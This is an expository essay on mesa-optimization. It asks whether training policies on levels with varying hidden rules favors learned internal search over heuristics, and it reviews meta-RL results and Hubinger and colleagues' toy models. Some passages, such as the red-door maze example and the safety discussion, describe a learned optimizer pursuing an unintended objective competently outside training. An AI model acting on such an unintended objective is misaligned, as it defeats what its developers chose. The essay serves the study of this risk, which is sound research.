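# How varying the rules across training levels can turn learned heuristics into mesa-optimization

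## What separates a set of heuristics from a policy that optimizes?

Mesa-optimization occurs when a machine learning model, itself the product of an optimization process, runs an optimization process of its own. Whether that happens may depend on what the model is trained on. A network that trains on one fixed game can succeed with heuristics, which are stored responses to recognizable situations, such as "press left when the key lies to the left". Training can instead use many levels, each with its own rules for how actions change the world and what earns reward. In some levels the left button might move the player right. A network does better in such training if it works out the rules during play, and it may do better still if it then searches for good actions under those rules. A system can have either of these abilities without the other.

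### Weights that change in training, memory that changes in play

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and learns to act in ways that earn more of them. Its policy maps what it has observed so far to its next action, usually by giving each available action a probability. If the policy is a neural network, its weights (the adjustable numbers that scale the signals between its units) determine that mapping. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) states the usual goal, which is to find weights that maximize the expected return. The return of a stretch of play is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

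Training raises the network's expected return J through many small changes to its weights θ. The network plays, and the training algorithm estimates how J would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that increases J: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is a small step size. This is gradient ascent, which works like gradient descent but increases reward instead of reducing error. The procedure reinforces whatever raises the expected return, whether that is a better heuristic or a better calculation.

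After training, the weights usually stay frozen, but a recurrent network's behavior can still change. The network passes a set of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next, and its actions depend on that state as well as on the current input. Duan and colleagues built their method on this. They drew a new task, or level, for each trial and let the network play several episodes of it. At each step, the network received its previous action, the reward, and a flag for the end of an episode. Its hidden state carried over between episodes of the same trial and was reset before the next trial.

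One test was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds. With ten arms and 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 on average. The trained network, whose weights stayed fixed during the pulls, earned 83.5. An approximation to the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem, earned 82.8.

This is learning within a level, which researchers call in-context learning when transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) do it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes it as learning by a simple forward pass, in which the network updates only by taking in another data point. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy over many tasks so that it picks up each new one quickly. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) scores the policy by the sum of its returns over all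 attempts at a task, across a distribution of tasks, so using an early attempt to explore can raise the score by improving later attempts.

### The bottle cap and the definition of an optimizer

We can't tell what kind of computation chooses a policy's actions just from seeing the policy improve during play. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Under this definition, gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights, and so is a route planner that compares roads by travel time.

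On this definition, a system that achieves a result is not necessarily an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running a search or computing a score, though an observer who looked only at outcomes might describe it as a device for maximizing retained water. The optimizer was the person who designed the cap by looking through possible ways to close a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues put image classifiers in the same category as the bottle cap, because training optimizes them for low error but they generally don't optimize anything themselves. The same may be true of a game-playing policy, which can play superbly using thousands of finely tuned reactions, all selected beforehand by training.

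Heuristics are enough for some tasks. A program can play perfect tic-tac-toe by following a short list of rules, such as completing a line when it can and blocking its opponent's line when it must. A program that explored every continuation would also never lose, but training doesn't have to produce one because the rules are enough. Someone who watched only the games could have trouble telling the two programs apart.

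That difficulty is Evan Hubinger's main reason for defining an optimizer by its internals. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he argued that a model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics can produce the same results throughout training and then behave very differently somewhere new. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that it might be easier to define optimizers by their behavior, since gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and researchers understand little of what happens inside networks. Hubinger granted both premises but replied that if the two models behave identically in training, their behavior cannot explain why training produces one and not the other. He argued that the explanation has to come from the training process's inductive biases, such as a preference for simpler solutions, and that those biases concern the model's internals.

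The reply seems right as far as it goes, but nobody can apply the definition without examining the network's internals. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the field had no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that any given model would be hard to judge because networks are opaque. Some researchers prefer looser definitions, and the choice of definition affects which trained networks count as optimizers.

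### Base optimizer and mesa-optimizer

If a trained network meets the definition, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, and its criterion is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The mesa-optimizer is the trained network, and the criterion its own search uses to rank options is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training happened to find that produced good scores.

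Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the network itself when it runs a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside it. Not every network has a mesa-objective. One can always invent a goal that fits a system's behavior, but a bottle cap's goal would be "behave like a bottle cap", which predicts nothing new. Mesa-optimization is also not limited to games. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that it can occur whenever a flexible model trains by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.

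A toy case from the 2019 paper shows how the two objectives can differ. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a score of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gave 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same scores in every training maze, so training cannot select between them. If the agent's search ranks plans by redness, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

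The difference between heuristics and search matters for safety because, in situations where heuristics might just stop working, a policy that searches can pursue an objective nobody chose with all its competence. Search could also arise in a system whose programmers never meant it to optimize anything, and drive it to extreme actions outside its intended scope.

Mesa-optimization is easy to confuse with meta-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because a mesa-optimizer sits one layer below the base optimizer, while a meta-optimizer sits one layer above it. A meta-optimizer is assigned the task of optimizing, such as tuning another network's gradient descent. In mesa-optimization, the assigned task can be anything. For example, a network trained only to escape mazes might end up running a search because search helps it escape.

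Policies trained by meta-reinforcement learning are hard to classify as either heuristics or optimizers. The designers want a network that learns quickly, but they train it only on reward, so any learning procedure inside the network emerges because it earns reward. Hubinger and colleagues judged in 2019 that this line of work, including *RL²*, came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing research. Even so, a network can acquire a learning procedure that doesn't search over actions.

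### Learning within a level without search, and search without learning

A policy that learns within a level takes in information by accumulating evidence in memory, so its play improves while its weights stay fixed. Internal search is a process for turning information into an action, in which the network generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and picks one.

A device can learn the bias of a coin without comparing plans. If every bias is equally likely at the outset, the best estimate of the chance of heads after s heads in n tosses is (s + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 1/2 before any toss and 4/5 after three heads in a row. The device can learn the bias of each new coin by keeping two counts and applying this formula.

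In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks of this kind and on four two-armed bandits, drawing new hidden parameters every 20 steps. For a bandit with win-or-lose payouts, an optimal player needs to remember only how often each arm has succeeded and failed, and it can look up precomputed values. The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from optimal players. The researchers could also translate an optimal player's memory states into a network's hidden states, and back, with little change in the outputs. The task can therefore be done without search, by updating a few running totals and looking up a response, although the results don't rule out some form of search inside the networks.

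In Sokoban, by contrast, layouts differ from level to level, but the rules never change and the whole board is visible, so the policy has no rules to discover. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and cannot pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a recurrent network that learned the game from reward alone. Certain channels of the network's hidden state mark, for each square, the direction in which a box will later move. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, and when two routes compete, the more strongly active one suppresses the other.

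To test whether the network relies on these paths, the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels that carry them, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports signs of internal planning in a related Sokoban agent, such as the agent building up its plan over successive rounds of computation.

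*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier analysis of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues dissected, found with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate each, and select the one with the highest predicted value. It may instead use heuristics to refine a single plan. The later finding of two routes active at once, with one shutting the other down, suggests more comparison of options than that description allows. But this is competition between path fragments rather than a ranking of finished plans, so the network is a good, though not undisputed, example of internal search.

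Programmers can build both learning and search into one system by hand. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes an algorithm that does both. It starts with a range of beliefs about how its environment works and learns by updating them with Bayes' rule after each observation. It searches for an action by drawing one possible set of dynamics from its current beliefs, simulating an episode under them, and recording the outcome in a tree of possible futures. It repeats this many times and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote the search and no training process found it.

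*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) comes nearer to a learned combination. Its network moves through 4 × 4 mazes with visible walls and one hidden rewarded square. Each time the network reaches the square, it is moved to a random spot and must return, as often as it can within 20 simulated seconds. The weights are frozen by then, so the hidden state has to hold the goal's location. At any step the network can move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or run a "rollout", which takes 120 milliseconds and simulates up to eight of its own likely moves. It receives the result as an input, which can make it more or less likely to actually take the simulated moves. After training, the network used rollouts on about 30% of its steps and came close to optimal performance both in finding the goal and in returning to it.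 The designers built in the ability to run rollouts, but the network learned when to run them and how to act on the results.

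## What must a policy do differently when the rules change from level to level?

Different kinds of variety in training call for different abilities, as a small invented game illustrates. The player moves one square at a time across a grid towards a goal. Some squares are plain floor, and others have a red, blue, green or yellow tile. Each color has one fixed effect within a level. It can be safe, kill the player and end the attempt, or push the player one square further in the direction of travel. Four colors with three possible effects each give 3⁴ = 81 rule sets. The player gets several attempts at a level, and each attempt earns more reward the sooner the player reaches the goal.

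### From a memorized route to working out the rules

If training uses only one level, with one layout and one rule set, a fixed list of moves such as "right, right, up, right" solves the game perfectly, and the policy can ignore the screen. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) gives the same example with mazes. An agent trained in one maze learns the solution to that maze, while an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring new ones.

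If the layout changes but the rules don't, the policy has to respond to what is on the screen. If red always kills, green always pushes, and blue and yellow are always safe, the policy can get by on reactions such as "if the next square towards the goal is red, go around it". It can also plan a route using rules that training has built into its weights, as the Sokoban network seems to do. Either way, it doesn't have to work out the rules during play.

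If the rules vary but are printed in a legend beside the grid, two levels with identical layouts may need different routes, so the policy's behavior must depend on the legend. The policy still needs no memory, because the current screen contains everything relevant. It might hold 81 sets of reactions and use the legend to select one, or it might run a single procedure that takes the legend as an input. The essay *What is inner alignment?* describes a richer hypothetical case, in which a language model trains on a new board game each episode and reads the rules in ordinary language. To win, the model has to work out the game's goal from the description and plan its moves accordingly.

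Without the legend, the screen no longer determines the best move. The policy has to experiment, remember the result and adapt. One step onto a red tile shows what red does, which cuts the 81 possibilities to 27, and testing the other colors cuts them to 9, 3 and finally 1. A good policy will often skip some of these tests, because it doesn't matter what yellow does if no useful route crosses yellow. Tests can also be dangerous, since each untested color has a one in three chance of being deadly. After testing, though, simple reactions may again be enough, such as avoiding whatever color killed the player last time.

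The game becomes much harder if the rules interact. Suppose a tile's effect depends on its own color and on whether the player arrived from plain floor or from one of the four colors. There are then 4 × 5 = 20 combinations with three possible effects each, which gives about 3.5 billion rule sets, far too many for a policy to store a separate set of reactions for each. The route is also no longer obvious once the rules are known. A green tile might push the player onto a yellow one, which is harmless when entered from the floor but deadly when entered from green. A policy can infer the rules and then plan by searching for a route that works under them before it moves. Search is useful here but not strictly required, because a policy might also do tolerably well with cautious reactions, such as keeping to combinations that have already proved safe.

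### What a policy loses without memory

After a policy dies on a red tile, its next attempt starts from the same screen. If its only input is the current screen, it gives every action the same probability as last time, so it is just as likely to walk onto red again.

A simpler problem shows how large this loss is. There are two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 per pull and the other 0. Each level lasts ten pulls, and a coin flip before the level decides which lever gives the reward. A memoryless policy pulls the left lever with some probability p. Since the left lever is the rewarding one in half of all levels, the expected reward per pull is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for any p. The policy's expected reward per level is therefore 5, and training cannot raise it.

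A policy that remembers its last pull and the result can try one lever, stay with it if it gives a reward, and switch if it doesn't. The first pull earns ½ on average and the other nine earn 1 each, for a total of 9.5. No policy can beat this, because the first pull is always a guess.

This second policy learns within the level but does not search, like the device that estimates a coin's bias from two counts. It has two stored responses, "repeat after a win" and "switch after a loss", and applies them to one remembered fact.

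Trained networks show the same dependence on memory and feedback. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on bandit tasks. When they repeated the training without reward as an input, performance fell to chance on every bandit task. They also discuss an earlier experiment in a maze whose goal moved each episode. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which received only the current image, got no faster.

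### Hidden rules as an unobserved variable

The general problem has a standard mathematical form. Let θ stand for the hidden rules of a level, and let P(θ) be the probability that training draws those rules. This is the prior, and in the grid game it is 1/81 for each rule set. The policy never observes θ. It has only the history h of what it has seen, done and earned so far in the level. A belief b gives each rule set a probability in light of that history. After an action a and an observation o, which includes any reward, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

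b′(θ) = b(θ) P(o | θ, h, a) / Σ b(θ′) P(o | θ′, h, a)

The sum runs over all rule sets θ′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update raises the probability of rule sets that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. Tile effects in the grid game are deterministic, so the update eliminates every rule set that contradicts the observation. After a safe step onto red, the probabilities of 54 rule sets drop to zero and those of the remaining 27 rise to 1/27 each.

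When feedback is unreliable, beliefs change more gradually. Suppose the good lever pays 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. A win on the left lever raises the probability that left is good from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second win raises it to about 0.99. If the second pull loses instead, the probability returns to 0.5. Only the results count as evidence, not the choice of lever, because the policy chose without access to θ. Ortega and colleagues build this distinction into their version of the update.

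The policy then has to act on its belief. If s is the current situation on the screen, the highest expected return it can still get is

V(s, b) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′, b′)]

where the expectation E weights the possible rule sets by b, and s′ and b′ are the situation and the belief after the action. A policy that achieves this maximum is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more on average over levels drawn from the prior. The new belief b′ appears on the right-hand side, so an action can be worth taking for the information it brings.

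For example, suppose a shortcut in the grid game turns a corner on a red tile, and just past the corner is a blue tile that the player already knows is deadly. The shortcut works only if red is safe, which has probability 1/3. It earns 10 if it works and 0 if red kills the player or pushes the player onto blue. A detour over plain floor earns 4.

With one attempt left, the shortcut is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, and the detour is worth 4, so the detour is better. With two attempts left, taking the detour twice earns 8. Trying the shortcut first earns 20 if red is safe and 4 if it isn't, which averages 28/3, or about 9.3. Stepping onto red still lowers the expected reward from the first attempt, but it raises the expected total because the second attempt can use the result.

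Duan and colleagues trace this treatment of unknown rules to the dual control theory that A. A. Feldbaum published in 1960. "Dual" means that the controller influences both the state of the system and its own estimate of that state. Feldbaum noted that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the problem, could in principle find the solution but was usually impractical, as the grid game shows. In the simple version, for each color, the player either doesn't know its effect or knows which of three it has, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible beliefs. The version with interacting rules has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and dynamic programming needs a value for each belief in every position on the board.

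### How recurrent training produces such a policy

Duan and colleagues (at Berkeley and OpenAI) and Wang and colleagues (mostly at DeepMind) published nearly the same way around this problem in November 2016. Both methods train a recurrent network on its total reward per level, as in the bandit experiment with *RL²*, without calculating a belief or solving the equation for V. In the grid game, the network would start each new rule set with a fresh hidden state and carry that state through all the attempts in the level.

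Training on levels with different rules can produce something that works like a belief. The weights are the same in every level, so they can't record what red does in the current one, and that information has to go into the hidden state. A death on red might happen to leave a faint trace there that makes the network slightly less likely to step on red again. The network then gets slightly more reward than it would without the trace, so training strengthens both the trace and the response to it.

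Exploration can emerge in the same way. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the work leading to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, describes it as an implicit consequence of maximizing reward over several episodes. If training scored each episode separately, exploring in an early episode would earn no credit for the rewards it makes possible in later ones.

The argument holds only if different rules require different strategies, as Duan and colleagues state. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) found in *Learning Not to Learn* that training can also produce a policy that never explores when tasks vary too little or end too soon for learning to help.

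Among the tasks in the two 2016 papers, the random worlds that Duan and colleagues generated are the most like the grid game with hidden rules. Each world had ten states and five actions, and the researchers drew new transition probabilities and average rewards for each one. Over ten short episodes in a new world, the trained network collected 156.2 in reward, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed learning algorithm and 100.1 for random play. Over 100 episodes, the best hand-designed algorithm collected more, with 1,973.9 against the network's 1,913.7. The researchers think the network did well in short trials because it had learned to start exploiting early, when there was too little time to estimate the whole world.

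They also tested a network in first-person mazes, where the rules are constant but the layout and the target's position are hidden, so the network needs memory just as it does when the rules are hidden. In small mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, though the network sometimes did not retain the target's position and had to search for it again.

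Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a structure that a network could learn to exploit. In one experiment, each episode allowed five pulls on a machine with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, and the arm that paid 5 changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount indicated which arm paid 5. It paid 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten.

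The trained network had learned to give up some reward on its first pull to find out which arm was good. It pulled the eleventh arm first and then the good arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws one possibility from the current belief at each step and acts as if it were true. It never pulled the eleventh arm, because that arm isn't the best one under any possibility. Instead, it tried the other arms until it found the good one, which earns only 11 on average.

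Another of their experiments resembles the two-lever problem. It adapts Harry Harlow's 1949 study, in which monkeys repeatedly chose between two objects, one of which always hid food. After practice with many pairs, the monkeys needed only one choice with a new pair to learn which object to pick. In the version for networks, choosing one of two images earned a reward of 1 and choosing the other earned −1, and the images swapped sides at random. With images it had never seen in training, a successful network chose correctly from the second trial onwards, whichever image it had picked first. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached this level.

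What a network learns in this way depends on the levels it trains on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms whose odds always added to 1, so a result on one arm gave information about the other. These networks did better on such pairs than networks trained on independent arms, but worse on independent arms. The same could happen in the grid game. If every training level had exactly one deadly color, a policy could learn that a death on red means the other colors are safe. That habit would get the player killed in levels drawn from all 81 rule sets.

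One result from 2016 looked like evidence of planning. It came from the "two-step task", in which the first action leads to room X 75% of the time and to room Y otherwise, while the second action has the opposite odds. One room usually gives a reward and the other usually doesn't, and the two rooms' roles change between episodes. Suppose the player takes the second action, lands in X and gets a reward. A player following a simple habit would repeat the second action because a reward followed it, but one that takes the odds into account would switch to the first, which leads to X more often.

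The network switched, and Wang and colleagues suspected it did so without planning, although neuroscientists conventionally interpret switching as a sign of planning with an internal model. A system without look-ahead can make the same choices if it represents its situation in the right way, for example by remembering which room has been giving rewards and storing the best first action for each case. Wang and colleagues thought more diverse training might produce something closer to real planning, and pointed to earlier recurrent networks that trained on random mazes and learned to approximate dynamic programming.

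### Do the trained networks approach the Bayes-optimal policy?

Nothing in the training procedure mentions Bayes' rule, so it may seem odd that the result should have anything to do with it. Ortega and colleagues explain the connection by looking at what training minimizes. If τ is the full record of one level and ℓ(π; τ) is the loss of policy π on that record, the expected loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) ℓ(π; τ)

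Training estimates this by drawing rules and then a record of play under them, and averaging the loss over many such draws. The network's input includes the record but never θ, so it has to learn whatever behavior works best on average across all the levels that could have produced the same record, weighted by their posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule.

Coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 are the simplest example of this. One training coin in four will begin with three heads, and one in five will begin with four, so four in five of the coins that begin with three heads will land heads on the next flip. A network that minimizes its prediction error will learn that figure, which matches the formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s heads in n flips. The training data already contain the right proportions, so the network doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule.

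The theory also implies that an optimal predictor's hidden state should contain a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. For coins, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 pairs of counts, so an optimal predictor can treat many histories as the same. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, its memory states formed a pattern that closely resembled the grid of counts the theory predicts. They call the network's Bayesian update "amortized" because the network learns how to do it in advance, during training.

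Choosing actions is harder than predicting coins, because the training data depend on what the policy does and the optimal policy is unknown at the start. Ortega and colleagues describe a remedy: learn the values of actions while play is still nearly random, then shift gradually towards the actions with the highest values. If this process reaches its optimum, the resulting policy is Bayes-optimal for the distribution of levels used in training.

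Ortega and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. The network has to be able to represent the optimal policy, with enough memory for the histories it must tell apart, and training has to find that policy. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* gives essentially the same conditions. The second condition failed in one bandit experiment by Duan and colleagues. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network earned 438.9, while an approximation to the Gittins index earned 463.7. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the approximation, it performed as well as the approximation did. So the network could represent the better policy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it.

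Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on tasks small enough for the optimal solution to be known exactly. In prediction tasks, they compared the probabilities that the network and the optimal predictor gave to each outcome. In bandit tasks, several policies can be optimal, so they compared rewards instead. They also trained ten networks per task from different starting weights. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training, but all converged on the optimal behavior. This is good evidence that training tends to reach the optimum, at least in tasks of this size.

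The researchers' evidence about the networks' internals is weaker. Translating an optimal player's memory states into a network's was sometimes noticeably less accurate than the reverse. The researchers suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so an optimal predictor ends up in the same state after both, but a network may end up in two different ones. In bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that matched the optimal player's fairly well, probably because a large random network already gives almost every history its own state. Showing that a network has learned the optimal calculation therefore requires its outputs to match as well as its states.

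Mikulik and colleagues also point out that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to reach it, and that understanding the resulting imperfect policies would take further work. Comparing the network's policy directly with the optimal one would also be harder, because in the grid game with interacting rules, a researcher would first have to compute the optimal policy over about a trillion possible beliefs.

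## Why would training move optimization work into the policy?

Once a policy has worked out a level's rules, it still has to find good actions under them. Training can store those actions in the policy in advance, or it can produce a policy that searches for them during play. Hubinger and colleagues argue that more varied training levels favor search, and they give a small mathematical model of the trade-off. They also argue that a search procedure can be much shorter than the behavior it produces, so a training bias toward simple policies would favor search too.

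### Bits of optimization power

The model measures both training and search in bits of optimization power, which Yudkowsky defined in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of all possible outcomes to those at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second-best of eight outcomes puts the result in the top quarter, which is worth 2 bits. Each bit halves the set of options, so finding the single best of 1,024 routes takes 10 bits.

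Hubinger and colleagues reason that guaranteeing any standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits of optimization, because something has to rule out all the policies that fall short. Training can supply these bits by selecting finely tuned weights, or the trained policy can supply them by selecting finely tuned actions. In Yudkowsky's example of the chess computer Deep Blue, the programmers designed the program once, while the program had to optimize afresh in every game.

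Bits measure results, not effort, as one reader objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. This is awkward for the toy model, which assumes that training supplies bits roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If training tried policies at random, the best of 1,000 tries would typically be worth about 10 bits and the best of a million only about 20. Gradient descent is far more efficient, but there is no obvious reason why its later steps should halve the options as often as its early ones, so the model's bits are best read as units of a budget.

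### The toy model

Suppose an environment consists of N instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Producing a policy that can do x bits of search in each instance costs f(x) of them, and the remaining P − f(x) go into tuning stored responses. No response is useful in more than one instance, so each instance gets (P − f(x))/N bits of tuning. The policy can direct all of its search at whichever instance it is in, so each instance also gets the full x. The total per instance is

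(P − f(x))/N + x

and the best amount of search is the x that makes this total largest:

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no greater than P.

Because an extra bit of search helps in all N instances and an extra bit of tuning helps in only one, adding search improves overall performance until the next bit of it would require N bits of training, which is where f′(x) = N.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. For illustration, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². Then f′(x) = 2x and x* = N/2, up to x = 100, where the budget runs out.

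| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x) | Cost of search, f(x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search contributes very little to the total with ten instances, 40% with 100, and all of it from 200 onwards. The totals fall as N grows, so variety makes the task harder with or without search, but it reduces search's performance less. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which had to spread its tuning of plants over a huge range of situations and so gave them only simple responses, whereas an animal with a nervous system can do some of the optimizing itself.

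The change is smooth because of the choice of f. Suppose any search requires an extra 2,500 bits, because several parts must work together before it is useful. Then f(x) = 2,500 + x² for any x above zero. Below N = 100, the best choice is no search. At N = 100, no search and 50 bits of search both give a total of 100. Above that, search gives a lower total, so x* jumps from 0 to 50. If f(x) = 100x, x* jumps even further at the same N, from 0 to 100. The model therefore doesn't determine whether search would appear gradually or suddenly, and only experiments that vary task diversity can locate a threshold.

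A network's computing power also limits how much search it can do. If x cannot exceed 20, then even with 1,000 instances, training uses only 400 bits on search, which leaves 9.6 bits per instance for stored responses. The resulting policy mixes search with stored responses. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that using far more computation to train a model than to run it, as developers usually did, generally favored heuristics.

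### Counting the instances

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy. Suppose a game has ten independent switches in its rules, such as one for whether red tiles kill and another for whether the left and right buttons are swapped. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rule sets, but a policy doesn't need a separate set of reactions for each. It may need only 20 responses, one for each setting of each switch.

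Each of those responses applies in half of all levels, so a bit of tuning for one helps with 512 rule sets instead of one. The formula depends on the share of levels that a typical bit of tuning helps. If that share is one half, the effective N is 2. With the same P and f as before, the best amount of search is then 1 bit, compared with 100 bits for an effective N of 1,024.

The effective N rises when rules interact. If the right response depends on k switches at once, a stored response applies in only one in every 2ᵏ levels, so the effective N is 2ᵏ. With k = 5, the effective N is 32, and the best policy has 16 bits of search and 304.5 bits of tuning per level. With k = 10, it is the full 1,024, and all the training goes into search.

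The grid game has the same pattern. In the simple version, a response to one color's effect applies in a third of all levels. In the version with interacting rules, a route might cross six combinations of tile and approach, each with three possible effects, so a response stored for one set of six effects applies in only one level in 729. But a policy of keeping to combinations that have already proved safe applies in every level. The effective N therefore depends on how well the policy has to play as well as on the rules, because cautious play can reuse responses across more levels than excellent play can.

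Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague. One environment might keep its broad features and randomize the details, while another might have two very different families of levels with little variation within each. It is unclear which has the larger N. They suggest holding all but one kind of variation fixed and asking what happens as that one increases. They also conclude that developers might make mesa-optimization less likely by training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything.

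### Whether search gets more expensive as levels vary

The toy model also assumes that f does not depend on N, so a given amount of search takes the same optimization power to learn however varied the levels are. Hubinger and colleagues argue that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, though they concede that the independence is only approximate. For the model to hold, environments have to differ much more in how much optimization they need than in how hard optimization is to do.

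Even this is doubtful, because efficient search usually exploits the structure of a particular kind of problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but very hard in general. A procedure that works quickly under one family of rules may be useless under another, so training may have to build in knowledge of each family separately. A policy also can't search well unless it knows what actions are available, what they lead to and how good the results are. When the rules are hidden, it has to find out some of this during play, so useful search also requires the ability to do that.

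Suppose f(x) rises in proportion to N, with f(x) = (N/20)x². The best amount of search is then 10 bits for every N up to 2,000, so extra variety no longer favors search. If f(x) rises only with the square root of N, the best amount of search still grows with N, but more slowly than before. The argument therefore holds only if the optimization needed to make a search procedure cover more kinds of level grows more slowly than the number of levels.

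It seems plausible that one simple procedure could cover all the levels if they are generated the same way. In the grid game with interacting rules, a policy could search by simulating a move, looking up the tile's effect in memory, and repeating. This procedure is the same for all 3.5 billion rule sets, and only the remembered effects change. It is much less clear that one simple procedure would cover a collection of unrelated games.

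### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues' other argument can apply even with only one level. Training tends to favor simple policies, and one measure of simplicity is description length, the length of the shortest program that specifies the policy. A search procedure can be a compressed version of a complicated policy, because it contains instructions for finding the right actions instead of a list of them.

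In their example, a program must output a path through a single long, complicated maze. If the path passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each, a list of turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that searches outwards from the start until it reaches the finish, then traces its way back, might take a few hundred characters, or about 2,000 to 3,000 bits. Training that selects for short programs could therefore find one that solves every maze, even though it trained on only one. For a maze with 20 junctions, the list takes only 20 bits and is much shorter than the search program.

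Varying the rules should strengthen the argument. A list of actions needs a new entry for each rule set that calls for a different route, while a search procedure can stay the same. A policy that discovers a level's important features during play also doesn't need them described in advance. The levels do have to share some structure, because otherwise there is nothing to compress, as in a classification task whose labels are random noise.

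*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that description length ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow for all but tiny lists. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. In the essay's example, the limits are 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within those limits. Search would use operations that could have gone into better heuristics, and according to the essay, gradient descent probably doesn't favor short programs strongly enough to make up for this.

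How strongly training favors simple behaviors is unsettled. A reader of the essay replied that simple behaviors take up more of the space of possible weights, so training from random weights is more likely to end up with one. The author answered that gradient descent favors functions with a small norm, a measure of their overall size, which is different from having a short description. For example, a matrix of small random numbers has a small norm but generally no description shorter than itself.

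The author contrasts gradient descent with evolution, which has to compress the design of a brain to fit it into a relatively small genome. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck, as Hubinger and colleagues had also noted.

The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. No shortcut works there, so search needs little or no more computation than the alternatives, and a preference for simple programs might be enough to favor it. Levels with strongly interacting rules could be another such case, which would make the objection weaker for them than for most of what networks train on. The objection still applies fully to games like the one with ten independent switches, where a few heuristics per switch take little computation and are nearly sufficient.

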